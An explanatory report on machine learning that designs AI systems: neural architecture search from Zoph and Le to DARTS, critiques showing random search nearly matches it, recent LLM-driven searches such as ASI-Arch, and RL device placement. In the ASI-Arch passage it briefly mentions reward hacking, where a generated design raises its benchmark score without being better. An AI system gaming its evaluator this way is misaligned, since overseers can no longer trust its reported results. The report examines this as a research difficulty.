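# Meta-optimisation: machine learning that designs AI systems, and how much human work it displaces

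## What the tools do and why they are said to form a loop

Meta-optimisation uses one optimisation process, usually a learned one, to improve the design of a system that learns or runs learned models. That system may be a neural network, the software that prepares the network for a chip, or the chip itself. This work was already partly automated before machine learning was applied to it. *GenAI for Systems*, a Harvard survey (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes the older practice as a mixture of human expertise and algorithmic search, in which compiler writers drew on decades of experience, hardware architects used carefully tuned rules of thumb, and chip designers refined their layouts by hand with some help from software. Machine learning is now used in all of these jobs. By the survey's count, publications on AI for computer systems grew more than twenty-fold between 2017 and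 2025.

Meta-optimisation is narrower than machine learning for computer systems in general. In a conference keynote, Maas (2025) defined a learning-based system as one that uses machine learning to implement a system policy, meaning a rule for a choice that a computer makes repeatedly. His list of applications includes compilers and chip placement, but also database indexes and network routing. The loop argument depends on the applications that help produce the next AI system, and a faster database does little towards that.

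### Two nested loops

A meta-optimisation tool has an outer loop, which proposes designs, and an inner loop, which trains, compiles or simulates each design and returns a score. People normally fix the search space, the set D of designs that the tool may propose. They also supply the evaluator: the program, simulator or hardware measurement that produces the score. Where the design is a neural network, the problem is to

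choose d in D to minimise cost(d, w\*(d)), where w\*(d) is the set of weights w that minimises the training loss of design d.

Here d might be the number of layers and the size of each, and w the millions of numbers that training adjusts inside that structure. The cost might be the error rate on images not used in training, perhaps with a penalty for slowness. Finding w\*(d) takes most of the computation. To score one design properly, the tool has to train it, so a search over 1,000 designs that each train for an hour on one chip uses 1,000 hours of chip time. The outer loop usually can't follow a slope downhill, as ordinary training does, because a network can have three or four layers but not three and a half.

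In chip layout, the thing being designed doesn't need training. A design d is a list of positions for blocks on the silicon, so there are no weights to find and w\*(d) drops out, leaving the simpler problem of minimising cost(d). The inner loop is then a simulation or an estimate. Dividing a network among several chips is similar, because the division changes how long a training step takes but hardly affects what the network learns. In any of these problems, the outer loop may contain a neural network whose weights are part of the tool and are separate from w, the weights of the design.

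The evaluator usually limits how fast the loop can run. Tschand and colleagues list five problems that recur at every level from software to silicon, and the first is that programs now generate designs quickly while evaluation remains slow, expensive, noisy or incomplete. In hardware design, a single score can require a cycle-by-cycle simulation or a physical measurement. Researchers therefore often search using a proxy, a quickly computed score that stands in for the result that matters. A common proxy in chip placement is half-perimeter wirelength. For each group of points that a wire has to connect, the program draws the smallest rectangle around them and takes half its perimeter, then adds up the results. This takes little computation and correlates with later measures of quality, but it omits congestion, signal timing and the stability of the power supply. A layout can therefore score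 better than its baseline (the human design or older algorithm used for comparison) on the proxy but perform worse on the finished chip.

### Search methods

Three methods recur in the outer loop. The first, reinforcement learning (RL), trains a policy, normally a neural network, that takes in a description of the problem and gives a probability to each possible choice. The tool draws a design from those probabilities and the evaluator scores it. The training algorithm then makes the choices behind above-average scores more likely and the others less so. Training adjusts the policy's weights θ to maximise the expected reward E[R(d)], where the policy generates d and R(d) is high when the cost is low. Moore's *Google Invents AI That Learns a Key Part of Chip Design* explains that this needs no large set of labelled examples, and that the policy can improve with each design it produces. A policy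 trained on earlier chips may therefore need less search on the next one. Setting up such a system still takes considerable skill. A Google Brain paper on placement, summarised in Clark's weekly AI research newsletter (*Import AI 191*, 2020), recommends a reward that can be computed in under a second and that reflects reality. When there are hard limits, such as the memory of a chip, developers must either penalise designs that break them or build a policy that can generate only feasible ones. The second option needs more human oversight.

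Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs. In each round it copies some of the best, alters the copies, scores them and discards the weakest. It needs a way to alter designs and a way to score them, but no gradient or prior theory of what makes a design good. Many chips can score different designs at the same time. Random edits to software nearly always break it, so AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write the edits.

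Simulated annealing dates from the 1980s and works on one design at a time. The program makes a random change, such as swapping two blocks on a chip, and keeps it if the design's score falls (lower is better). If the score rises by Δ, the program still keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T, the "temperature", starts high and falls during the search. For Δ = 2, that probability is about 82% at T = 10, about 14% at T = 1 and close to nothing at T = 0.1. Accepting worse designs early on lets the program escape arrangements that no single swap would improve. Plain annealing carries nothing over from one problem to the next, so it often serves as the baseline for a learned method. Its strength as a baseline depends a lot on how long the experimenters let it run.

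### From a model's description to a chip

Mirhoseini (2023) divided deep learning systems into data, model, software and hardware. The tools covered here act on the last three. A researcher first describes a network in a programming framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The description amounts to a graph in which each node is an operation, such as multiplying two matrices or adding two arrays, and each edge carries data from one operation to another. Architecture search changes this graph.

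The network will run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as GPUs or Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). If a large network doesn't fit on one chip, its operations have to be split among several. Deciding which chip runs each operation is called device placement.

A compiler, such as Google's XLA, turns the graph into instructions for the particular chip. It merges neighbouring operations, settles their order, and places some arrays in the chip's small, fast memory and others in a larger, slower one. Compiler writers have traditionally made these choices with hand-written rules. Google Research's *Advancements in machine learning for machine learning* mentions earlier work, inside and outside the company, that sped up machine learning programs by using machine learning to make better compiler decisions. *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement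 Learning* (Wang, Sazanovich and colleagues, 2023) applied RL to the placement of arrays in memory.

The instructions rely on kernels, which are small, heavily used programs that each perform one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. According to Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a kernel that runs optimally on one chip may run poorly or fail on another, and even the next generation of the same family will need different tuning. Meta plans four generations of its own MTIA accelerators in two years, so it has to repeat this work every few months.

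The kernels run on a chip, whose designers must fit macros (large pre-designed blocks, most often memory arrays) and the logic around them onto the silicon. AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement learning method, places the macros.

| Where the tool acts | What the outer loop chooses | How the inner loop typically scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | Layers, their sizes and connections | Train the network and measure its accuracy |
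| Device placement | A chip for each operation | Run the network and time a step, or estimate the time |
| Memory allocation | Which data sits where, and when | Estimate or measure running time and memory use |
| Kernels | The code for one operation | Compile it, check its output and time it |
| Chip layout | Positions of macros | Estimate wire length and related properties |

A gain in any row below the first can make networks cheaper to train or run. The loop argument starts from the fact that architecture search, RL policies and language models all need a lot of training and running time, so cheaper computing makes these tools cheaper too.

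### How the argument took shape

Much of the early advocacy came from Jeff Dean, then head of Google Brain, the company's deep learning research group. McLellan (2017) reported on his keynote at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, in *Machine Learning for Higher Performance Machine Learning*. Dean made the case more fully the next spring, in a talk published as *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018* (Dean, 2018). He said that Moore's law had slowed and chips no longer delivered the gains of earlier decades, while operating systems and storage software made almost no use of machine learning. He hypothesised that learning belonged throughout the computer. One of his examples was device placement by RL, with the measured time of a training step as the reward. He said the method needs a good metric for something people care about, a condition that later retellings tend to leave out.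 He also regarded a clean interface between learned components and low-level systems as an open problem.

Later in 2018, at a symposium in Beijing, Dean listed five ingredients of a plausible future for the field. Two of them were hardware specialised for machine learning and the use of machine learning to map models onto hardware (Qiu, 2018, *Google AI Chief Jeff Dean’s ML System Architecture Blueprint*). According to the same article, there is a practical reason for hurry. A chip takes two years to design and must then stay useful for three, so Dean and the computer architect David Patterson advised chip designers to look five years ahead.

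Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, the Google researchers who developed what became AlphaChip, based their 2020 argument on that delay. Mirhoseini told Moore that some new networks ran poorly on existing accelerators because engineers had designed those accelerators about two years earlier, before the networks existed. If AI could shorten the design cycle, chips would fit current networks better, and better chips would then speed up AI. Their paper called this "a symbiotic relationship between hardware and AI". The proposed benefits were faster design, which would let a team design more chips in the same period, and better chips, which Goldie hoped would run faster, use less power and cost less to build.

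Commentators had already described the other half of the loop, in which better chips lead to better tools. Clark wrote in *Import AI* in 2018 that faster processors would let researchers run architecture search more quickly, which should drive further progress. Dean (2022), in *Systems and Machine Learning*, described the same dependence as a burden, because automated design methods multiply the demand for computing at a time when single-core processor speeds have levelled off.

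The term "flywheel" was in use in this discussion by March 2020. In a post titled "Unstoppable AI Flywheels and the Making of the New Goliaths", the AI researcher Delip Rao drew together several Google and DeepMind papers on making computer systems more efficient. Clark relayed Rao's point that such techniques might compound, and used his own term for them, "meta-computation optimization". He expected the methods to become strategically important but left open how much speed a company would gain from them. Like Rao, he was thinking about competition between companies, and he wondered how far those that used these methods would pull away from those that did not.

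By 2024, the claim was being made about a specific system, AlphaChip. Clark's *Import AI 386* describes a loop in which Google trains a larger AlphaChip model, uses it to lay out better TPUs, manufactures those TPUs and trains the next AlphaChip on them. He described AlphaChip as "compounding on itself". Later descriptions use bolder language. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence, and *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, published by their investor Sequoia Capital, describes their vision as recursive self-improvement, with AI designing the chips that accelerate AI. In *Import AI 482*, Clark used the same term, abbreviated to RSI, about a benchmark meant to help AI systems write kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. The term now covers loops with very different cycle times, since a kernel can go into service soon after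 it passes its tests, while a new chip takes years.

Advocates also commonly say that engineers will stop designing systems and start managing the learning algorithms that design them. This claim has no clear first author, and this report uses the closest early version, from Dean's 2018 talk. He described the usual recipe for a machine learning solution as data, computation and a machine learning expert, and asked whether more computation could replace the expert: "Can we get the human out of the loop for solving every new problem". He was motivated by a shortage of experts. He guessed that 10,000 organisations were using machine learning in real products while 10 million had data that would suit it, so nobody was available to do much of the work he wanted to automate. He also wanted to speed up the search for a solution, since a person who runs 50 experiments has to study the results before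 choosing the next batch, whereas a program can feed them straight back into the search.

Dean did not say in that talk what the displaced expert would do next. Qiu went further and described automated machine learning as involving "no human expert decisions". Clark came closer to describing a new occupation. He observed, also in 2018, that when developers of AI-first software find a fault, they tend to write a program that learns the fix, where they would once have written a rule.

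Two claims follow, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the gains compound, meaning that a chip, compiler or kernel improved by AI makes the next tool better or quicker to build, so that the next round brings larger gains or comes sooner than it otherwise would. A series of separate improvements that each required fresh human effort would not count as compounding. The second is that the tools replace human work, in Dean's sense that computation takes over what an expert used to do for each new problem. Testing this claim requires counting both the hours experts no longer spend on the design and the hours people spend on the search space, the evaluator and checking the results.

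## Searching for network architectures

Architecture search is the most direct attempt at what Dean described in 2018, because it uses computation to find a network that an expert would otherwise design. The difficulty is the number of possible networks. If a network has ten layers and each layer can be any of six operations, there are 6^10 combinations, or about 60 million. Training all of them for one GPU-hour each would take about 6,900 GPU-years.

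Real search spaces are much larger, since the connections between layers can vary as well. The search space in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) consists of 12-layer networks, with six possible operations in each layer and any pattern of connections from earlier layers to later ones. Four of the operations are convolutions, which pass a small grid of weights (a filter) across an image. The other two are types of pooling, which replaces each small patch of the image with its average or its maximum. This space contains 6^12 × 2^66 networks, or about 1.6 × 10^29. A search can train only a tiny fraction of them, so most research has focused on how to choose those networks well and score them with little computation.

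### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of others. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), dates the field's modern resurgence to their paper. They tested the method mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, of which 10,000 serve as the test set. One round of the search works as follows:

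1. The controller outputs a network description one item at a time. For each layer it gives the height of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), their width (the same options) and their number (24, 36, 48 or 64). It draws each item at random from a set of probabilities, and the result becomes an input to the next choice. It also draws the connections from earlier layers.
2. The program builds that network and trains it on 45,000 images for 50 epochs, or passes through the data.
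3. The program measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. The reward is the best accuracy from the last five epochs, cubed, which widens the gaps between good networks.
4. The program uses the reward to adjust the controller's weights by RL.

For a batch of m networks, the adjustment follows the gradient estimate

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ (Rₖ − b) ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ),

where aₜ is the t-th item in the description of network k, Rₖ is that network's reward, θ stands for the controller's weights, and b is a moving average of earlier results. If a network scores above b, every choice that went into it becomes more likely, including any poor ones that the good ones outweighed. The method can only separate the two by averaging over many networks, which is why it needs so many.

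Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each training eight networks at a time, so 800 networks trained at once on 800 GPUs. The search started with six-layer networks and added two layers after every 1,600 networks, until it had trained 12,800. Later papers give different durations for the search. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days, Pham and colleagues give 21 to 28, and the 2023 survey gives two weeks. The longer figures are more credible because Zoph and Le co-wrote both papers that give them. The total is between 11,000 and 22,000 GPU-days. If all of that time went into training the 12,800 networks, each took 20 to 40 GPU-hours, so the single hour in the opening example was optimistic.

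The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images. The closest human design, a DenseNet built on a similar scheme, misclassified 3.74%, a difference of nine images in 10,000. Another DenseNet reached 3.46% with an extra technique for saving parameters. Zoph and Le had not used that technique, and they said this made the comparison inexact.

People also contributed a good deal to the 3.65% error. The simplest version of the search produced a 15-layer network with 5.50% error. When the researchers let the controller also set the stride (how far a filter moves at each step), the search space grew and the error rose to 6.01%. They then placed two pooling layers themselves, grouped the other layers into blocks of three and changed the permitted numbers of filters, and the search found a 39-layer network with 4.47% error. Adding 40 filters to every layer by hand then reduced the error to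 3.65% and increased the number of parameters from 7.1 million to 37.4 million.

The method did better against human designs on text. On Penn Treebank, a small standard collection for language modelling, Zoph and Le searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that a network applies again at each word. The new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous best model. Perplexity is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that follow. When Zoph and Le put the cell into Google's translation system without retuning anything else, the system gained 0.5 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. To test whether the trained controller helped, they also ran the Penn Treebank search with random choices instead. The trained controller's best cell was better than the random search's, and so was the average of its top cells.

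### How the cost fell

Few laboratories could use 800 GPUs for a month. Over the next two years, researchers reduced the compute needed to a few GPU-days or less by changing the search space and the way they scored candidates.

Zoph and colleagues made the first large cut to the search by looking for a small building block instead of a whole network. They had noticed that successful human designs repeat the same motif many times. Their search designs two cells, one that keeps the size of its input and another that halves its height and width. The final network, called NASNet, stacks copies of both. Each cell has five blocks, and for each block the controller picks two inputs, an operation for each from a list of 13, and a way to combine the results. That makes 50 choices for the two cells, however deep the final network is. The researchers fixed the order in which the cells are stacked and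 chose the 13 operations from those common in published designs.

Cells also let them search on CIFAR-10 and use the result on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The search ran on 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, although these chips were faster than the ones Zoph and Le had used. On CIFAR-10, a large NASNet had 2.40% error, against 2.56% for the best human design. On ImageNet it classified 82.7% of images correctly, 1.2 points above the best published human design. An unpublished human design had also reached 82.7%, but needed nearly twice as much arithmetic per image. The gain was clearest in networks small enough for phones, where NASNet scored 74.0%, against 70.9% for the best human design that needed similar computation.

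These are strong results, but they come from the developers' own tests, compared with other people's published numbers. They also depend on how the network is trained. Cutout, a human-designed technique that blanks out a random square in each training image, reduced a small NASNet's error on CIFAR-10 from 3.41% to 2.65% with no change to the architecture.

#### Sharing weights

Even with cells, the search trained every candidate from scratch, recorded its accuracy and threw the weights away. Pham and colleagues removed this waste with a method called ENAS, which represents the whole search space as one large graph and each candidate as a subgraph. Each operation at each position has a single set of weights, shared by every candidate that includes the operation.

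The search alternates between two phases. In the first, the controller stays fixed while the program makes one pass through the training data. For each small batch of images, the program draws a random candidate from the controller and updates the shared weights that the candidate uses. In the second, the shared weights stay fixed and the controller trains for about 2,000 steps, with accuracy on a small batch of validation images as the reward. Finally, the program draws several candidates, scores each on one batch, and trains only the best from scratch.

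This search took less than half a day on one GPU. The cells it found reached 2.89% error with cutout, compared with 2.65% for the small NASNet. In *Import AI #82*, Clark saw the lower computing requirements as a way to move a large amount of design work from scarce human experts to plentiful computers, freeing researchers to invent new building blocks for the search to combine.

The shared weights are a proxy for each candidate's own fully trained weights. Because they have to serve many candidates, they aren't ideal for any one of them, so the ranking during the search may differ from the ranking after full training. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) makes this objection to ENAS and adds that the training procedure is not guaranteed to converge.

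#### Making the choice continuous

ENAS still learned by trial and error from a reward. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, replaced the choice between operations with a mixture of them, so that ordinary gradient descent could find the design. Where a cell needs one operation between two points, DARTS runs all the candidates and adds up their outputs, giving operation o the weight

exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′), where the sum runs over all the candidate operations o′.

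If three operations have α values of 2, 1 and 0, they get weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A small change in α makes a small change in the output, so there is now a slope to follow. The search then solves a two-level problem:

minimise L_val(w\*(α), α) over α, where w\*(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α).

Here w is the network's ordinary weights, L_train is its error on the training images, and L_val is its error on separate validation images. This is the general formula for the outer and inner loops, with continuous numbers replacing the list of designs D.

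An exact solution would require training the network fully after every change to α. DARTS approximates w\*(α) with a single training step, w − ξ∇L_train(w, α), where ξ is the step size and the gradient is with respect to w. The algorithm updates α by descending the validation error at those adjusted weights, then updates w by descending the training error, and repeats. Setting ξ to zero saves time by using the current weights unadjusted, but the final error was 3.00% instead of 2.76%. When the search ends, DARTS keeps only the operations that α weights most heavily and trains the resulting network from scratch.

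Keeping two separate sets of images mattered. When Liu and colleagues optimised α and w together on all the data, the best cell had 3.56% error, and a variant that alternated between them had 4.16%. They suspected that α had overfitted the training images. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents the two-level formula as the basis of gradient-based search, and notes that most such methods search only for a cell to keep computation manageable.

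| Search | How it scored candidates | Search cost in GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, Zoph and Le | Trained each one separately | About 11,000–22,000 | 3.65% |
| NASNet cells, Zoph and colleagues | Trained each one separately | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| ENAS cells, Pham and colleagues | Shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS cells, Liu and colleagues | Shared weights and gradients | 4 | 2.76% |
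| Random DARTS cells, Liu and colleagues | Trained 24 briefly and kept the best | 4 | 3.29% |

The developers measured all of these errors themselves. All the rows except the first include cutout, the GPUs differ, and the compute figures leave out the final training. Even allowing for this, the compute needed for the search fell by a factor of more than a thousand, while the error changed by about a quarter of a point among the cell-based methods. People, rather than an architecture search, devised all of these reductions in compute.

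### How much the search itself contributes

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that random cells also performed well, as the last row of the table shows. The best of 24 random cells had an error of 3.29%, within about half a percentage point of DARTS. It also beat the best human design in Zoph and Le's comparison, although that design was trained without cutout. If random cells are this good, much of the credit belongs to the people who chose the operations and decided how the cells fit together.

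Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested this with a stronger version of random search. They argued that earlier papers had compared their methods with weak versions, which either drew very few samples or trained every sample fully. Their version draws architectures at random, trains all of them briefly, drops the worst and trains the rest further. With about as much computation as DARTS, it reached 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, against the published 2.89% for ENAS. The difference is four test images, which is effectively a tie. On Penn Treebank it reached a perplexity of 56.4, against 56.3 for ENAS, a figure they took as the published result but could not reproduce with the code first released. DARTS still did better than this baseline on both tasks.

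Li and Talwalkar then removed the controller from weight sharing. Their program trained the shared weights on randomly drawn architectures, then used those weights to score more random architectures. This matched DARTS on CIFAR-10 and gave the best result yet reported for architecture search on Penn Treebank. Most of the benefit of the methods that need less computation therefore seems to have come from scoring architectures with shared weights, and little from learning which ones to score next.

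They also checked whether anyone could repeat the published work. Of 12 papers on new search methods at three leading conferences since 2018, none supplied everything needed for an exact reproduction. Half had released no code for the search, and the rest had released code without the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices. Ten of the 12 reported only the best architecture they had found, presumably from one run, and luck can strongly affect such a result.

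#### Random networks with the same training

A tie with random search could still mean that both methods find unusually good networks. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, measured what the search adds to an average network from the same space. They took eight methods, including DARTS and ENAS, and five image collections. For each combination they drew eight architectures at random from the method's own search space, ran the method eight times to get eight more, and trained all 16 with the same recipe. They reported the relative improvement,

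RI = 100 × (accuracy of searched networks − accuracy of random networks) / accuracy of random networks.

This comparison cancels any advantage from the search space or training method, since the searched and random networks share both. On CIFAR-10 the scores ranged from −0.48 to 0.74, with 0.32 for DARTS and 0.01 for ENAS. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched networks were worse than the average random one. Only PDARTS beat the average random network on all five datasets. Some gains were larger, such as 2.87 for StacNAS on CIFAR-100, but ENAS scored −3.44 on that same dataset. The average random network is also easier to beat than random search, which keeps the best of several draws.

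This result conflicts with a 2018 test by Pham and colleagues. They drew a pair of cells at random and trained it the same way as the pair ENAS had found. The random pair had 6.77% error, compared with 3.54% for ENAS, and they concluded that the controller was crucial. But they drew only one pair, too few to estimate the average well, so the eight runs by Yang and colleagues are better evidence.

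To find out where the accuracy came from, Yang and colleagues trained eight random DARTS networks under different recipes. The plainest recipe used none of the usual tricks, while the fullest added cutout and other alterations to the images, longer training and a wider network. Accuracy differed by more than 3 percentage points between these two recipes, whereas the largest gain they had seen from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69. With the fullest recipe, the best of the eight random networks was 98.15% accurate, only a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time.

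Yang and colleagues also drew 214 random networks from the DARTS space and trained each one fully. Their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23. Liu and colleagues had reported an error of 2.76%, or 97.24% accuracy, which is within one standard deviation of that mean. When Yang and colleagues replaced the available operations with a deliberately worse set, the average fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed layout of the cells mattered more than the operations that the search selects.

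The networks perform so similarly that even their ranking is unstable. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random networks twice, changing only the random seed. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs swapped order. Changing the number of cells altered the ranking about as much, and some networks moved 18 places. This is a problem for DARTS, which searches with a network of eight cells and then builds the final one from 20.

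The study covered only methods that needed less than four GPU-days, so it did not test NASNet or the original search by Zoph and Le. Six of the eight methods it tested used shared weights. Most of the methods' developers had tuned their settings on CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues reused those settings on the other collections, which may have worsened some methods' results there. Yang and colleagues weren't hostile to the field, though, since Carlucci had developed one of the eight methods.

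#### What the defenders can say

The evidence is stronger for searches that use a lot of computation. Zoph and colleagues compared their trained controller with random choice, training the same number of networks for each, and the controller's best network was more than 1% more accurate. They measured this after only 20 epochs, so the gap may have narrowed with further training. The gap was also smaller than in Zoph and Le's earlier experiment, which used a much less refined search space, and they took this as a sign that the new space was well built.

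When experts narrow the space to cells that nearly always work, the search takes little compute but can add little. In a wide space, good networks are rarer, so a learned search can add more, but it needs many more trials. The critiques are therefore evidence against the claim that these low-compute searches replaced the designer, because the designer's knowledge had gone into the search space and the training recipe. They are weaker evidence about what a well-funded search of a wide space could do.

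Other researchers responded by reducing the computation needed for fair comparisons. The subtitle of *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022), "NAS Evaluation is (Now) Surprisingly Easy", is evidently a reply to Yang and colleagues. The suite brings together benchmarks that look up an architecture's accuracy in a table of earlier results or estimate it with a trained model. A researcher can then simulate a whole search on an ordinary processor and repeat it with many random seeds. This addresses the complaints about computation and reproducibility, but it doesn't by itself make the searches more useful, and a table can only cover a search space that somebody has already defined.

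Clark described a Google study that compared evolutionary search with RL, giving each 450 GPUs for about a week. Evolution improved faster early on, but the two ended at about the same accuracy.

### Architecture search since 2025

Recent work applies these ideas mostly to language models, where training a single candidate from scratch can cost more than an entire search did in 2018. One way to reduce this cost is to start with a trained model and search for a better or smaller version of it. Gu and colleagues called this "post neural architecture search" in the title of their 2025 paper on the Jet-Nemotron model.

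*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026) shows how the approach works in a released model. NVIDIA wanted a text-and-image model that would run on a local machine with 24 GB of memory. It started from a trained parent with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion active for any one piece of input, and cut these to 74 billion and 9 billion. The search first rearranges the parent's components without changing its output, so that it can then mask some of them out. A small set of trainable numbers, the architecture router, determines which components remain.

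People set the target size by working back from the available memory, the number of bits per parameter and the expected length and number of requests. They also fix how many of the model's specialised sub-networks, or experts, handle each input. Two training signals are then used at the same time. One adjusts only the router, while the other, distillation, adjusts both the router and the remaining weights to make the smaller model imitate its parent. As in DARTS, gradients shape the design and the weights together, but here the weights start from a working model, and the search can only remove parts of that model's design.

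Other searches look for small language models that suit particular hardware. *LLMForge* (2026) does this for edge devices, which are machines such as phones that run a model locally. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) searches mainly for fast hybrids, which are networks that mix different types of layer. A second search in the same paper aimed to make the best use of a given number of parameters. The paper reports that the resulting network scored at least 1.21% higher on a set of reasoning tests than every other model tested at the 500-million-parameter size, and that its perplexity was at least 0.74 lower. The paper also introduces a way of normalising the weights during training that improved results on architectures no search had produced. As with NASNet and cutout, the finished model's quality therefore reflects a human training recipe as well as the search.

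These models are small or compressed, so they reveal little about how companies design their largest ones. NVIDIA's parent model is not at the frontier either. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the architectures of their flagship models, so outsiders cannot tell whether architecture search was used to design any part of them. Public evidence supports only the narrower claim that developers now use architecture search to fit language models to limited memory and hardware.

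#### Language models as the designers

A different line of work replaces the controller with a language model that writes the new architecture as code. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes one such system, ASI-Arch, which runs in a continuous loop. Its Researcher module receives summaries of earlier architectures along with human knowledge of the field, then writes the reasoning behind a new design and the program for it in a single pass. Each proposal must pass two checks, and one that fails is returned with specific comments for revision. The Engineer module tests the designs, the Analyzer studies the results, and the Experience Repository keeps a record for later rounds. The method resembles AlphaEvolve's evolutionary rewriting of code, applied to network structure.

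Earlier searches required someone to list the permitted operations in advance, and working in code removes that limit. The paper acknowledges that it also brings other difficulties. Language models know relatively little about architecture design, because the literature is small and specialised. A new layer also has to fit into a large body of existing code, where a single mistake can spoil the training without any error message. The most serious problem is evaluation, because the only way to judge a design is to train a model from scratch and run benchmarks. This is expensive and open to reward hacking, where a design raises its score without being a better architecture. To limit the cost, ASI-Arch explores many designs first and then verifies the promising ones.

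Claims that language models have discovered new architectures need the same controls as earlier claims about architecture search. A language model trained on human designs can produce a good network by slightly varying one of them, much as a random draw from the DARTS search space produces a good cell. A fair test would compare the model's networks with random variations of the same starting designs, using the same training recipe and number of trials for both. A group other than the developers would run the test and repeat it with several random seeds.

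## Dividing a network among chips

Architecture search determines what a network computes, and device placement then assigns each part of the computation to a chip. Using several chips lets some operations run at the same time, but data passed between chips has to cross a link that is much slower than a chip's own memory.

Suppose a network has two branches that take 6 ms each, and a final 2 ms operation that joins their outputs. One chip runs all three in turn and takes 14 ms. Two chips can run the branches at the same time, but one output must then move to the other chip, so the total is 8 + c ms, where c is the transfer time. The second chip therefore saves time only when c is below 6 ms. For example, the total is 9 ms if the transfer takes 1 ms, but 15 ms if it takes 7 ms.

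Real networks have thousands of operations, and the best chip for each one depends on where its neighbours run. Engineers therefore relied on simple rules, such as giving each layer its own GPU. In his 2018 talk, Dean called this a good human design but said the right choice is less obvious when some layers need more computation than others.

### Learning a placement by trial and error

Mirhoseini, Pham and colleagues (2017), in *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rule with an RL policy. Their method works as follows:

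1. People put operations that belong together into groups. For Inception-V3, an image classifier, they reduced 31,180 operations to 83 groups.
2. The policy, a recurrent network, reads a description of each group: the types of operation, the sizes of their outputs and their connections. It then picks a device for each group in turn, and each pick becomes an input to the next.
3. A worker machine runs the network with that placement for ten training steps, discards the first timing and averages the rest.
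4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that faster placements become more likely.

With one CPU and four GPUs, there are 5^83 (about 10^58) ways to place Inception-V3. The policy learns by the same training rule that Zoph and Le used for architecture search, except that it learns to lower the square root of the step time instead of raising accuracy. The researchers found training more stable with the square root than with the raw time. When a placement failed, usually because it needed too much memory, they applied a large fixed penalty, set by hand for each network.

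They tested the method on machines with one 18-core Intel CPU and two or four Nvidia K80 GPUs. Dean's slides give the results as 19.3% faster than a human expert for a translation model and 19.7% faster for Inception-V3. Both figures are in the paper, but they measure different things. The 19.3% for the translation model comes from a caption. The model's printed step times fall from 4.73 to 3.92 seconds (17%) on four GPUs and from 4.99 to 4.04 seconds (19%) on two. Its total training time fell from 229.6 to 165.7 hours (27.8%). The researchers attribute the difference to overheads in how their RL system measures a step.

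The 19.7% saving for Inception-V3 is in the time to reach 72% accuracy, compared with synchronous data parallelism. In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the network and processes its own share of the examples. In the synchronous version, the copies wait for one another before each update. An asynchronous version, without the waiting, took less time per step and was ahead of the learned placement early in training, but the learned placement later overtook it.

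The size of the gain on a third network, a language model, depends heavily on the baseline. The expert rule of one layer per GPU took 3.81 seconds per step on two GPUs and 4.46 on four. The learned placement put everything on one GPU and took 1.57 seconds, less than half as long. But an engineer who tried one GPU would have got the same time.

The search also took a lot of computing. It ran for 12 to 27 hours and used up to 20 copies of the policy, each with four or eight worker machines. At most, 160 machines with four GPUs each would run for 27 hours, using about 17,000 GPU-hours. The better placement saved 64 hours on one four-GPU machine, or about 255 GPU-hours, in each training run of the translation model. It would take 68 training runs to save as many GPU-hours as a search of that size would use, or 15 runs if the search had four workers per copy and lasted 12 hours.

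### Bigger graphs and policies that transfer

Grouping by hand took expert time and ruled out any placement that split a group. In *A Hierarchical Model for Device Placement*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2018) trained a second network, the Grouper, to assign each operation to one of 256 groups. Another network, the Placer, assigns each group to a device. They trained both networks with the same reward. The method handled a translation model with 83,712 operations.

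On machines with K40 GPUs, the method cut the step time of a two-layer translation model from 2.13 to 0.84 seconds (60.6%) and that of a four-layer one from 3.64 to 1.69 seconds (53.7%). For the eight-layer version, its placement was 4.9% slower than the human experts' placement. For two other networks, it chose a single GPU and gained nothing. Dean's slides showed only the 53.7% result. The best of ten random groupings took 3.20 seconds on the four-layer model, so most of the gain there depended on the learned Grouper.

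The search also needed much less computation than before. With one four-GPU worker and one more GPU for the policy, it took under 2.5 hours, or 12.5 GPU-hours, to find a placement that ran the four-layer model at 1.94 seconds per step. One pass through a large translation dataset takes about 562,500 steps, so this placement would save 265 hours. The paper counts these as GPU-hours, but the machine has four GPUs, so the saving is about 1,060 GPU-hours. By either count, one training run would save more GPU-hours than the search used.

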